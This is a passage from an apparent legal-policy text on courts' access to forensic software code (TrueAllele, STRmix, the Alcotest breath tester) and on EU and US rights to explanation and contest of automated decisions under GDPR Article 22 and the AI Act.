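The prosecutors asked the appeal judges to reconsider, arguing that the judges had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021)), but the judges refused. Meanwhile, the trial court had issued its order, the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, on 1 March 2021. The order seems to follow the Californian patent model closely, since it cites a federal civil rule and provides for companies' in-house lawyers. It limits use of the code to Pickett's case, bars experts who have worked for a competitor, and keeps the code secret after the case ends.

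The New Jersey Supreme Court granted a temporary stay on 4 March 2021. On 9 April it declined to hear the prosecutors' appeal and refused a longer stay (*State v. Pickett*, 2021), which left the ruling in force. There appears to be no published decision on what any inspection found or how the prosecution ended.

Schwartz said that within a month of the ruling, other defendants had cited it in two requests to the state's criminal justice division. Both requests were made in a child pornography case and were for software unrelated to DNA. She maintained that the judges had meant the ruling to cover only TrueAllele.

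Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, the company's own list of rulings, covers twenty-three state cases. Two of them end with an order for access, Pickett's and an earlier one in Virginia, where a court ordered production in 2019 and added a protective order in December 2020. In most of the others, the court refused access. The list leaves out federal cases, including one in which a judge followed the New Jersey ruling in Pickett's case within weeks.

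### A build that runs

The federal case was the prosecution of Lafon Ellis in Pittsburgh. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews called TrueAllele a "black box" in a declaration for his defence (*Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews*, 2020). Matthews, a computer scientist, had led the study that ran New York's software with its hidden function on and off. In February 2021 she and Nathaniel Adams explained what access to the code would have to include to be useful (*Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*).

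They asked for an ordinary computer with a keyboard and mouse, and for code they could build into a working program, which requires the libraries the code depends on and the developer's build instructions. They also wanted permission to install static and dynamic analysis tools, neither of which an expert can use with only a printout and a pen. Static tools search the code without running it and can flag some types of error, measure how complex each part is and show which parts the developer's tests never reach. Dynamic tools run the program one step at a time, so an expert can watch each number change as the program calculates the likelihood ratio.

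Adams and Matthews also asked for the documents that normally accompany careful software development, such as the program's requirements, design and test results. These would help them compare what the developer intended with what the code does. If the documents did not exist, that would be informative too. They expected undetected faults to be more common in this kind of program than in ordinary software, because it is complex, has few users and produces answers that people can seldom check by hand.

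An expert can use a list of past changes to decide where to look. In a Nebraska case, Adams had received a 46-page log for the part of TrueAllele that calculates and displays likelihood ratios, and he counted 101 uses of the word "bug". Ellis's lawyers had not received the log. Adams and Matthews treat the 101 uses as separate bugs, but the log may mention some bugs more than once. Adams had written that not all of the bugs seemed to affect the program's quality substantially. The log apparently did not explain how the company had found them or how it had confirmed that they were fixed.

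How long an inspection takes depends heavily on these conditions. Perlin told the New Jersey court that a person might get through ten lines of TrueAllele's dense mathematical code in an hour. Adams and Matthews cite research on code reviews for a rate of about 200. For a program of 170,000 lines, this gives:

170,000 ÷ 10 = 17,000 hours

170,000 ÷ 200 = 850 hours

The first figure is about eight and a half years of full-time work, which would cost $4.25 million at an assumed fee of $250 an hour. The second is about five months, which would cost $212,500. Perlin's rate is an estimate by someone arguing against disclosure, and the higher rate may be optimistic for code that consists largely of mathematics. Neither rate gives the real cost of an inspection, because experts use tools to find the parts that matter and concentrate on those instead of reading every line. The New Jersey judges also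 used Perlin's estimate against his side, citing it as proof that handwritten notes would not be enough.

Both rates are for people reading code. AI coding tools could presumably make the work much faster, but a defence expert can use them only if the protective order allows it. An isolated computer cannot reach a model that runs on another company's servers, and sending the code to that company would itself disclose it. The expert would need permission to install a model on the inspection computer, which a court that allows only pen and paper rules out.

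### Ellis gets the code and Wakefield does not

In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ruled for Ellis ten days after Adams and Matthews signed their declaration. The company had refused to disclose the code but had supplied the terms of a protective order it had previously complied with. Ambrose wrote that the DNA was undeniably central to the prosecution. She found the New Jersey ruling persuasive, though it did not bind her, and ordered the two sides to agree on terms.

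Defence experts eventually examined the code under court orders from January 2022, though at least one wanted more access than he received. Ellis then pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on the experts' findings. The plea is weak evidence about the software, because a defendant has many reasons to accept a deal.

In April 2022, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reached the opposite result in *People v. Wakefield*, a Schenectady prosecution in which Cybergenetics had been resisting disclosure since 2014. The court found TrueAllele generally accepted and upheld the refusal to disclose the code. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed only with the result, and objected to accepting the program based on its developer's work without independent scrutiny. A lower appeal court had earlier agreed with John Wakefield that TrueAllele's report was a kind of accusation, which gave him the right to question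 its author in court. But that court held that the author was Perlin, not the program, and that Wakefield's lawyer could cross-examine him.

Two years earlier, the same court had required a hearing on the city laboratory's software and stressed the need for support from scientists with no professional interest in it. Perlin did a large share of the research on TrueAllele, which makes the two rulings hard to reconcile. One difference is that Wakefield's trial judge had held a full hearing with expert witnesses, which the defendant in the earlier case had been denied. But cross-examining a developer is a poor way to find a fault he does not know about.

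### Anderson gets a running copy

On 31 October 2019, Pennsylvania police searching Hunter Anderson's home found a gun in a bag that also held his identification. He was on parole and could not legally have a gun. The state laboratory found DNA from several people on it but could not determine whether Anderson was one of them. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The trial judge, Brann, admitted the result in 2023 after a two-day hearing. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal that decision, and was sentenced to 78 months in prison.

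In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that the software was reliable enough for a jury to hear about. Federal judges use a different test from New Jersey's. They consider whether a method is testable, how often it errs, whether standards govern it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether its field accepts it, and no single factor is decisive.

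Anderson had received far more than Chubbs or the New York defendants. The prosecutors gave his lawyers:

- a description of the algorithm and materials on the testing of the program's two main parts;
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA data from his case and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory;
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes;
- the results of running five other developers' programs on the same data, all of which were similar to TrueAllele's.

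The defence does not seem to have used the running copy. Cybergenetics' *US v. Anderson* (2024) says that the defence refused to test the software. The company is describing an opponent, but Bove mentions no defence test either. This considerably weakens Anderson's complaint, because someone who turns down a practical way to look for errors has trouble showing that he needed another one.

The agreement among the five programs is also good evidence, because a coding error in TrueAllele would be unlikely to appear in five programs written by other people. The agreement is weaker evidence against a mistaken assumption that all of them shared, for example about how many people had touched the gun. Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself, but Anderson's experts could have repeated it with the programs whose code is open.

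Bove is less convincing on error rates. Perlin put the chance of a false match at about one in 146 trillion for a result as strong as Anderson's. No laboratory has samples from 146 trillion people, so this figure must come from a calculation. It can estimate how rarely a stranger's DNA would fit so well by coincidence, but it can't include the chance that an analyst chose a bad setting or a programmer made a mistake, which is surely much larger. Anderson argued this, and Bove answered that Anderson had shown no such mistake. An expert had testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, but nobody had connected that average to TrueAllele or to Anderson's result.

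One of Anderson's experts had seen the code in the Ellis case. Bove noted that, at the hearing, the expert identified no problem that tied the average error rate to TrueAllele, and that Anderson's lawyers never asked the Ellis court to relax its protective order so that he could say more. This is some evidence that the expert had found nothing serious, but it is weak because he had seen less than he wanted and the order limited what he could reveal. Without that order, Anderson could have learned from another defendant's inspection of the code.

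Bove disagreed most sharply with the New Jersey judges over whose acceptance counts. They wanted to know whether computer scientists, as well as DNA specialists, accepted TrueAllele, since the program depends on both fields. Bove thought acceptance by forensic DNA specialists was enough, because almost every science now uses software and he could see no natural limit once software engineers had a say. His worry is reasonable, but a geneticist who has never seen the code can only assume that the program carries out the method she approves of.

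He also gave little weight to a 2024 review in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, found too little public data for outsiders to assess such software independently. He considered peer review sufficient, even though Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies.

Another defendant could still get the code under this ruling. Bove wrote that an admissibility hearing "is not a criminal discovery device" and listed other rules that require prosecutors to share evidence. Most of those rules cover only what the prosecution possesses, and Cybergenetics keeps the code. Ellis had instead subpoenaed the company, and Bove did not say that Ambrose had been wrong to enforce the subpoena.

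Perlin praised the decision as a model of its kind in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. On the day of the ruling, his company claimed more than fifty favourable admissibility decisions and nine wins in nine appeals, including one in Louisiana's highest court about six months earlier (Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026)). The rulings it counted were on reliability, a question the appeal judges in Pickett's case had put off until the defence had seen the code.

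### Running the program or reading it

Bove argues that a defendant who can run a program can show that it does not work as its developer says. The New Jersey judges believed that one can tell whether the program follows its published method only by reading the code. How far testing can replace reading the code depends on the kind of error an expert is looking for.

Tests on mixtures from known people reveal whether a program wrongly includes or excludes someone. They can also reveal whether its ratios are too large. Across all the results that people who did not contribute could produce, a correct likelihood ratio averages 1. It follows that no more than one such person in *x* can get a ratio of *x* or higher:

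P(ratio ≥ *x*, if the person did not contribute) ≤ 1 ÷ *x*

If an expert compared 27,000 non-contributors with a mixture, he should expect at most 27 ratios of 1,000 or more. Finding 300 would mean something was wrong. But he would need trillions of comparisons to check a ratio of 11.5 trillion this way. That limit hardly matters to Anderson, because a ratio a thousand times smaller would still be powerful evidence against him. Precision matters much more for a defendant like Kevin Johnson in New York, who faced a ratio of 156 for one of the guns.

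Such tests can miss a feature like the hidden function in New York's software. The function made almost no difference to the number of false inclusions in the tests by Matthews and her colleagues, so someone who only counted errors could have overlooked it. Altering a suspect's DNA profile at one location could have exposed it, but an expert is much more likely to try that after finding a reason to in a change log or the code. A defendant with a running copy but no change log would have to guess which alterations to test.

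Reading code can show that a program follows its published method, but not that the method's assumptions suit a particular sample. It shows even less about a trained model, so an expert examining one would rely mainly on the kind of access Anderson had: a running copy with thousands of test cases and a record of every change.

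## The Alcotest breath tester and STRmix: what outside review finds

Nathaniel Adams found the hidden function in New York's software by reading its code, but one success is little evidence of how often such reviews work. Two other programs provide more evidence. In 2007 New Jersey's highest court had outsiders examine the code of the Alcotest, a machine police use to measure the alcohol in a driver's breath. Defence experts have inspected STRmix, the DNA program that replaced New York's, and its developers publish a list of its known errors.

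### A machine with two sensors

*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008) is the court's opinion in the Alcotest case, which began when twenty people charged with drunk driving in Middlesex County challenged their breath test results. In New Jersey, a high enough result is sufficient for a conviction without other proof that the driver was drunk.

Draeger's Alcotest measures each breath with an infrared sensor and a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. A driver normally blows twice, which gives four readings. If they agree closely enough, the machine takes the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.079 becomes 0.07. Otherwise, the driver blows a third time.

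Michael Patrick King, a retired judge, heard four months of evidence for the New Jersey Supreme Court and found the machine reliable. Draeger had refused to show its code, so he had to rely on tests with known concentrations of alcohol. Hoens saw merit in the argument that how a machine works matters little if it keeps giving the right answer. But constitutional rights were at stake, and when Draeger later joined the case, the court sent it back to King for a review of the code. The court's order in *State v. Chun* (2007) limited the review to whether two versions of the software "reliably analyze, record and report" results.

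### The lost reading

The review raised four main issues, and only one of them could make the machine report a wrong result. This was a buffer overflow, which happens when a program tries to store more data than it has set aside room for. The Alcotest had room for four readings. When a driver blew three times there were six, and the program lost the fuel cell's reading of the second breath. Suppose, with invented figures, that the readings were:

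| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.081 |

The first breath does not match the others, so the machine should ignore it and take the lowest of the remaining four readings, 0.079, which it would report as 0.07. Instead, it loses that reading, takes 0.081 and reports 0.08, New Jersey's legal limit. Bruce Geller, an expert working for Draeger, found the error, and Draeger's programmer, Shaffer, then admitted in court that he was responsible for it.

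Two of the other issues were methods that the defendants had not known about. A fuel cell responds more slowly as it ages and begins to read too low. When a check with a known solution revealed this drift, the Alcotest raised the driver's fuel cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two sensors:

largest adjustment = ¼ × (infrared reading − fuel cell reading)

If the infrared sensor reads 0.084 and the fuel cell 0.079, the adjustment can add 0.00125, enough to change the reported result from 0.07 to 0.08. The court accepted the rule because it only partly corrected a known underestimate. But Draeger had promoted its two measurements as independent, and several witnesses had cited their independence as a reason to trust the machine. Hoens acknowledged that the rule undercut that marketing. Both independent experts who evaluated the code had missed the rule, and the defendants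 learned of it only when Shaffer revealed it.

The other method concerned the infrared sensor, which produces a reading every quarter of a second. The program averages the first two readings, then averages that result with the third, and so on, so the last reading counts for half of the final figure. For readings of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, an ordinary average is 0.075, while the Alcotest's method gives about 0.081. The court approved this method too, because the last air to leave the lungs comes from deepest inside them and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, since the machine accepts a breath only after the readings have levelled off.

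The fourth issue was a disabled safety feature that should have shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The experts mostly expected a machine in that state to freeze rather than print a false result. A defence expert also claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the court regarded these as matters of style or theory.

### Why the court kept the Alcotest

The court admitted the machine's results because the individual readings were accurate and the machine had measured known solutions correctly, but it attached conditions. The state had to correct the overflow and, in pending cases, recalculate every result based on three breaths. Recalculation was possible because the Alcotest prints all six readings, whereas New York's DNA reports did not show that the program had discarded a location. The court also ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months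 instead of once a year, restore the shutdown feature, print the software version on each report and give public notice of future changes. These changes were system correction because they helped drivers who had never questioned their results.

Some faults were found before anyone examined the code. King's first report had found that women over sixty may be physically unable to blow the 1.5 litres the machine required, so a woman who tried her best could be charged with refusing the test. The court lowered the requirement for these women to 1.2 litres and barred prosecutors from using most of the earlier failed attempts as evidence of refusal. King had also objected to the wide gap the software allowed between readings. The state had doubled the allowed gap, which reduced the number of third breaths and so made the overflow rarer. The court restored a narrower one.

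The defendants also objected to how the machine estimates blood alcohol from breath alcohol. It uses a ratio of 2,100 to 1 for everyone, although the true ratio varies from person to person. The court kept the ratio because it underestimates blood alcohol for the vast majority of people, but accepted that it may disadvantage a few. This was the closest the case came to a misaligned objective, because the law limits alcohol in the blood and the machine measures alcohol in the breath. The defendants could challenge the ratio without seeing the code because it was already known.

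### Fourteen errors in STRmix

The developers of STRmix set out its record in February 2021, in the statement in which they complained about the briefs supporting Corey Pickett, the defendant who won access to TrueAllele's code. STRmix reported that outsiders had inspected its own code three times and that people had found fourteen errors in the program since its release:

| How the error came to light | Found by users | Found by developers |
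|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed an odd result | 2 | 1 |
| Someone recalculated the program's intermediate steps | 3 | 8 |

None of these errors came to light through a code inspection or a court case. The inspectors missed some that were already in the code they read. The developers' own testing often found errors during preparation of a new version, when laboratories already had the faulty one.

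In their brief in Pickett's case, however, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews wrote that flaws in such programs, including STRmix, had often been found only when someone reviewed the code for a court case. In other briefs in the case, the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that independent researchers had found errors in STRmix that created false results in sixty cases in Queensland, Australia, and Upturn called STRmix's errors "outcome-determinative".

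The Queensland claims come from a 2015 article in the Courier Mail newspaper. According to the developers, the laboratory's own analysts noticed the error while using the program. The laboratory amended its statements in 24 of the 60 cases, always before the case came to court, and the changes to the likelihood ratios were minor. In some of the 24, the reported figure stayed the same because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found the error in only 22, or about one in 900.

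On Queensland, the developers' account is better supported than the briefs'. The developers have an obvious interest in it, and their statement does not give the ratios before and after the correction. But the newspaper article reported that the old and new ratios appeared to be the same in its most prominent case, the murder of Joan Ryther. The briefs had no comparable evidence that the error decided any case.

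The briefs had a stronger source in *State v. Fair*, a prosecution in Washington state. Adams had read STRmix's code in 2014 under a strict protective order. The judge wrote that Adams had identified potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software" and that he could not have learned about any other way. Pickett's lawyers quoted this accurately. But the developers checked the transcript and found that Adams had said only that he learned things from the code that he could not have learned elsewhere, and that they were important for understanding how the program worked. His testimony is a good reason to allow access, but it is not evidence of an error. Adams may know of one, but the protective order keeps him from saying so. Such orders also make it hard for outsiders to check the developers' claim that inspections have found no errors.

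### Twelve days on STRmix

A New Jersey judge examined these questions in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025). Prosecutors had charged Caneiro with murdering four members of his family, two of them children, in November 2018. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge ruled on two versions of STRmix, one used by Bode, a private laboratory, and the other by the state police.

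The prosecution's experts included John Buckleton, who helped create STRmix. The defence called two forensic scientists and three software engineers: Heimdahl, Adams and Paul Martin of Johns Hopkins University. The engineers mainly objected that STRmix had not been independently checked in the way that IEEE 1012, a voluntary engineering standard, recommends for the most critical software. Under that standard, testers should be separate from the programmers, report to different managers and be funded separately. Adams conceded that STRmix came closer to the standard than any rival, but he did not believe in "partial credit".

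Their best argument was that a validation study can miss errors that look like correct answers. In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, a brief for Caneiro, Lerer (2025) imagined a known contributor for whom the program gives a ratio of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000. Such a study would count all three as correct because each points to the right person, but it could not show which figure the program should have produced.

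Lemieux replied that anybody can check the figure, since STRmix writes out every step of its calculations. Steven Myers, a criminologist at California's Department of Justice, had found three errors by redoing calculations in Excel. Lerer cited Buckleton's testimony that a single sample involves too many calculations for a person to check. Both points can be true, because a patient expert can test many steps without repeating all of them. But Lemieux also wrote that tests on samples with known contributors had revealed every coding error in STRmix, which conflicts with both Myers's method and the developers' own figures. How the errors were found matters because recalculation can catch the plausible but wrong ratio that worried the engineers.

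Lemieux ruled for the prosecution on every point. More than 120 American laboratories used STRmix, and Buckleton counted nine billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to the sample. The program's principal developers had written or co-written 95 of the more than one hundred published articles on it, but Lemieux thought anonymous peer review was enough of a check. In Caneiro's own case, STRmix and traditional analysis gave consistent results for a pair of jeans. This is good evidence for the result on the jeans, but weaker evidence for results on samples too poor for traditional analysis.

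Lemieux refused to treat STRmix like an aircraft's autopilot, which can fail and kill people before anyone intervenes. A jury considers a DNA result before it can lead to a conviction, and the defence can cross-examine the expert who presents it. But these safeguards work only if someone in court can recognize a wrong figure, and neither a juror nor an analyst can do so by looking at it.

No appeal decision on the ruling appears to have been published. In New York, a defendant argued in a motion filed in August 2025 that STRmix was unreliable for DNA mixtures from five or more people. Judge Karen Gopee refused even to hold a hearing on the software.

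### Why nobody finished the review

Lemieux observed that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review of STRmix essential but that none of them had completed one. Heimdahl based his opinion on the program's documents. He had also repeated newspaper accounts of errors in earlier cases, including in his brief for Pickett, and cross-examination showed that those accounts were inaccurate.

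Adams had three days with the older version in November 2022. He had expected a copy he could run while reading the code, but he could not get it to work. He asked for further documents and received them on the first afternoon, but then found he also needed a licence file. He testified that he had told the developers' lawyer about his problems. Lemieux first called the evidence on this ambiguous, but later wrote that the record clearly showed Adams had not asked for help. Adams did not try again in the eight months before he signed his report.

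Martin read parts of both versions. He contacted the developers when he ran into trouble, and they solved the problem. He thought the code was "quite good", but he had only "surfed" across most of it and was not looking for bugs. He would have liked to watch the program run, but the defence had not hired him to do that. He did notice that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the space available, though nobody showed that this had affected a result.

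Lack of time doesn't explain much of this. Caneiro's lawyers had predicted that the first review would take one day, Adams had three, and more than a year passed before the hearing. Money more likely explains Martin's narrow assignment, though the opinion doesn't give a reason. Lerer wrote that full checking can take up half of a program's development budget, which a public defender cannot pay. But a review can fall well short of full checking and still be much more thorough than surfing the code.

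The terms of access mattered most to Adams. According to Lerer, he turned down paid work on the newer version because people cited his earlier, restricted reviews as proof that the code was sound, while protective orders and the threat of lawsuits kept him from correcting them. The ruling partly supports him. Lemieux accepted that surviving a review does not prove a program reliable, but he still counted Martin's brief reading as a form of peer review in STRmix's favour. But according to the opinion, the terms did not stop a defence expert from making a more serious attempt at a review.

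By running STRmix in court, defence lawyer Christopher Godin exposed a disagreement between the program and Bode's analyst that the laboratory's own reviewer had not caught. The analyst had compared one sample by eye with the profile of a family member and excluded that person with more than 99% confidence. When Godin had her follow along as he ran the same comparison, the program gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of that person having contributed. The analyst said she was "freaking out". After a break, she explained that Bode had since stopped excluding people on such grounds. The ratio was too low for Bode to report, and the fault lay in the laboratory's old rule, not in the code.

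### Slips and undisclosed methods

STRmix's record suggests that users and developers find most numerical errors, because they run the program constantly and can compare its steps with the calculations it is supposed to perform. Outside reviewers have found none, but Adams did most of the inspections himself and under restrictions, so this is weak evidence of what a full review could find. The Alcotest's overflow error only partly fits this pattern, since Draeger's expert found it while doing a review that a court had ordered.

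Undisclosed methods are different because their makers already know about them and would have no reason to treat them as errors in testing. Outsiders learned of New York's function and the Alcotest's drift rule only after defendants had fought for access to the code. Even with the code, the Alcotest's reviewers missed a rule that its programmer later revealed. A court that wants to know what a program does should therefore question its programmers as well as open the code to review.

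The method that found eleven of STRmix's fourteen errors would reveal less about a trained model. STRmix follows a mathematical model that its developers have published, so someone can work out what each figure should be. Repeating a trained model's arithmetic would show only whether the computer had applied the learned weights correctly, not whether those weights were good.

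## The European right to contest and the Dun and Bradstreet judgment

New Jersey's drivers had to persuade the state's highest court before anyone outside Draeger examined the Alcotest's code. People in the European Union have had a general right to contest fully automated decisions since May 2018. Whoever makes such a decision must also explain it to them. A dispute in Vienna over a €10-a-month phone contract has since tested how much explanation they can demand.

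### What Article 22 gives

The right to contest comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them to a similar degree. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

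Organizations may make such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not specify.

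Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many decisions that use AI. Eric Loomis could not have used it even in the EU, because a judge sentenced him after seeing his risk score, and a separate EU directive covers criminal justice. Article 22 also does not specify what a reviewer must consider or what must happen if the person is right. This comes close to what Stewart calls a forum without standards.

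### Whose decision is a credit score?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender had turned down a consumer after seeing a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision, much as SafeRent did in Massachusetts.

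In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the lender made the decision without knowing how the scoring agency, SCHUFA, had calculated the score, and SCHUFA denied deciding anything. The CJEU disagreed with SCHUFA and held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 now fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

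The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. This matters for correcting systems because a company can be in breach before any customer complains. But in the consumer's own case, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA had met its duties. Customers usually cannot see how much weight a lender gave to a score, so it is hard for them to contradict a lender who claims to have considered other things.

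### Ten euros a month

The Vienna dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically judged her unable to afford it. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), she complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it could not tell her any more without revealing a trade secret.

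In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that this did not explain her score. The company still disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, officials refused because they thought the company had already done enough. CK then challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court.

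That court noticed that the explanation did not match the decision. The company had sent CK a score and other information showing that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The explanation apparently described a different calculation, so she had not been careless in failing to understand it.

The court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed to know. The expert's list was:

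- the personal data that had gone into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points.

CK could use this information to recalculate her score, but getting the same total would not prove that the company had used that formula. A formula that gives her 20 points for her age and 60 for her address produces the same total as one that gives her 50 and 30. The expert therefore also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. An invented formula that fit her score would be very unlikely to fit thousands of others.

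Anyone using the list would also need the data behind the other people's scores, which the GDPR protects. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether CK could have these data with the names removed, or whether only a court or regulator should see them.

### An explanation of what the system actually did

In February 2025, the CJEU held that people may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It based this on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company cannot refuse because its system is too complicated to explain.

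The explanation must be concise and clear, and must show the person which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people would not understand it. The judges suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling a customer how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company requires a score of 500 and gives a customer 480. It tells her that three more years at the same address would have added 30 points. She now knows that moving house counted against her, and she can correct the company's records if they have the wrong date for her move. But she still does not know whether people who move often are less likely to pay their phone bills.

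CK's contradictory score led to the ruling's most useful passage for detecting hidden methods. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described, CK was entitled to see the real one. The company also had to explain why its result differed from the one it had obtained with "equal weighting". When an explanation doesn't match a decision, the affected person can therefore demand an account of the method behind the decision.

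But CK had also asked, through the Vienna court, whether the information must let her verify the explanation. The judges confirmed her right to check her own data but did not say she must receive the formula or the comparison scores on the expert's list. She could receive a clear explanation and have no way to test it, which is the second of Stewart's five failures.

### A judge weighs the secrets

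The company had claimed trade-secret protection. Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

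This reverses the order in the Chubbs case, where the defendant had to show why he needed the source code before a judge would consider how to protect it. CK does not have to guess what the company is withholding, because someone independent sees the disputed material first, even if she never sees it herself.

How much this helps her depends on who does the checking. The city's officials had accepted the company's explanation, and the court in Vienna needed an expert to identify what was missing. An official who finds a fault may also be unable to tell the public about it, since the GDPR binds data protection authorities to professional secrecy. But these authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, which a single customer cannot.

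There appears to be no published account of what CK finally received. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she won her case in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling. There also appear to be no EU-wide figures on how often people ask for such explanations or contest decisions under Article 22, so nobody can tell whether CK's persistence over a phone contract is typical.

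### Two laws in revision

Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in late 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would end the current approach, which prohibits automated decisions with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of this change from the first draft by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments.

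The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, presented Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it also stated that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier to use.

The same draft dealt with abuse of the right to see one's data, the right CK's claim depended on. The Commission had wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who used this right for purposes other than protecting their data, which could have affected anyone gathering evidence for a dispute with a lender. The Council draft instead required the company to show that the person had an abusive intention.

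The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two sides can start negotiating only after that, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including systems for hiring, education and credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organization that made it what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A bank customer could therefore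 ask about a credit score even if an employee made the final decision. But Article 86 gives her no right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right to an explanation.

Article 86's start date is unclear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that law postponed most of the high-risk rules in the Act's third chapter. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. A company could argue that its system will not count as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, and no court appears to have settled the point.

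Some American states have created similar rights. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that has significant effects on them, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what would have produced a different result. If the data were wrong, people can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered, but this remedy is much less useful when the score has the wrong objective. In California, rules that businesses must follow from January 2027 let people opt out of many automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, though a business can often offer an appeal to a human instead. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with a right to appeal, but postponed it before it took effect.

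### Rules, standards and something to argue about

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on audits and assessments of whole systems. In 2021, the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies, in addition to system-wide regulation. They gave the same reasons that justify due process, such as catching errors and giving people a say in decisions about them. They also noted that European regulators had given little useful guidance on how the right to contest should work.

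Kaminski and Urban identify two choices for anyone designing such a right. The first is whether to set the procedure by detailed rules or by a general standard. Under an American law on credit card bills, one of their case studies, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. Article 22 is much closer to a general standard. With detailed rules, both sides know what to do, and it is easy to spot a company that does nothing. A standard can suit many kinds of decision, but the company gets to interpret it first.

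The second choice is whether to grant only a procedure or also a substantive right, which defines what makes a decision wrong. The credit card law lists the errors a customer can complain about, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. Article 22 lets people contest a decision but does not specify the grounds on which they should win. Other laws may supply those grounds, as housing discrimination law did for Mary Louis.

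This second choice matters more for misaligned systems. To win a dispute over her tenant score, Monica Douglas would have needed a right to a score that predicted how tenants behave, as well as a good appeals procedure. The credit card law is an encouraging example partly because it deals with faults that customers can easily detect, such as a parcel that didn't arrive, whereas they don't know what a scoring formula predicts.

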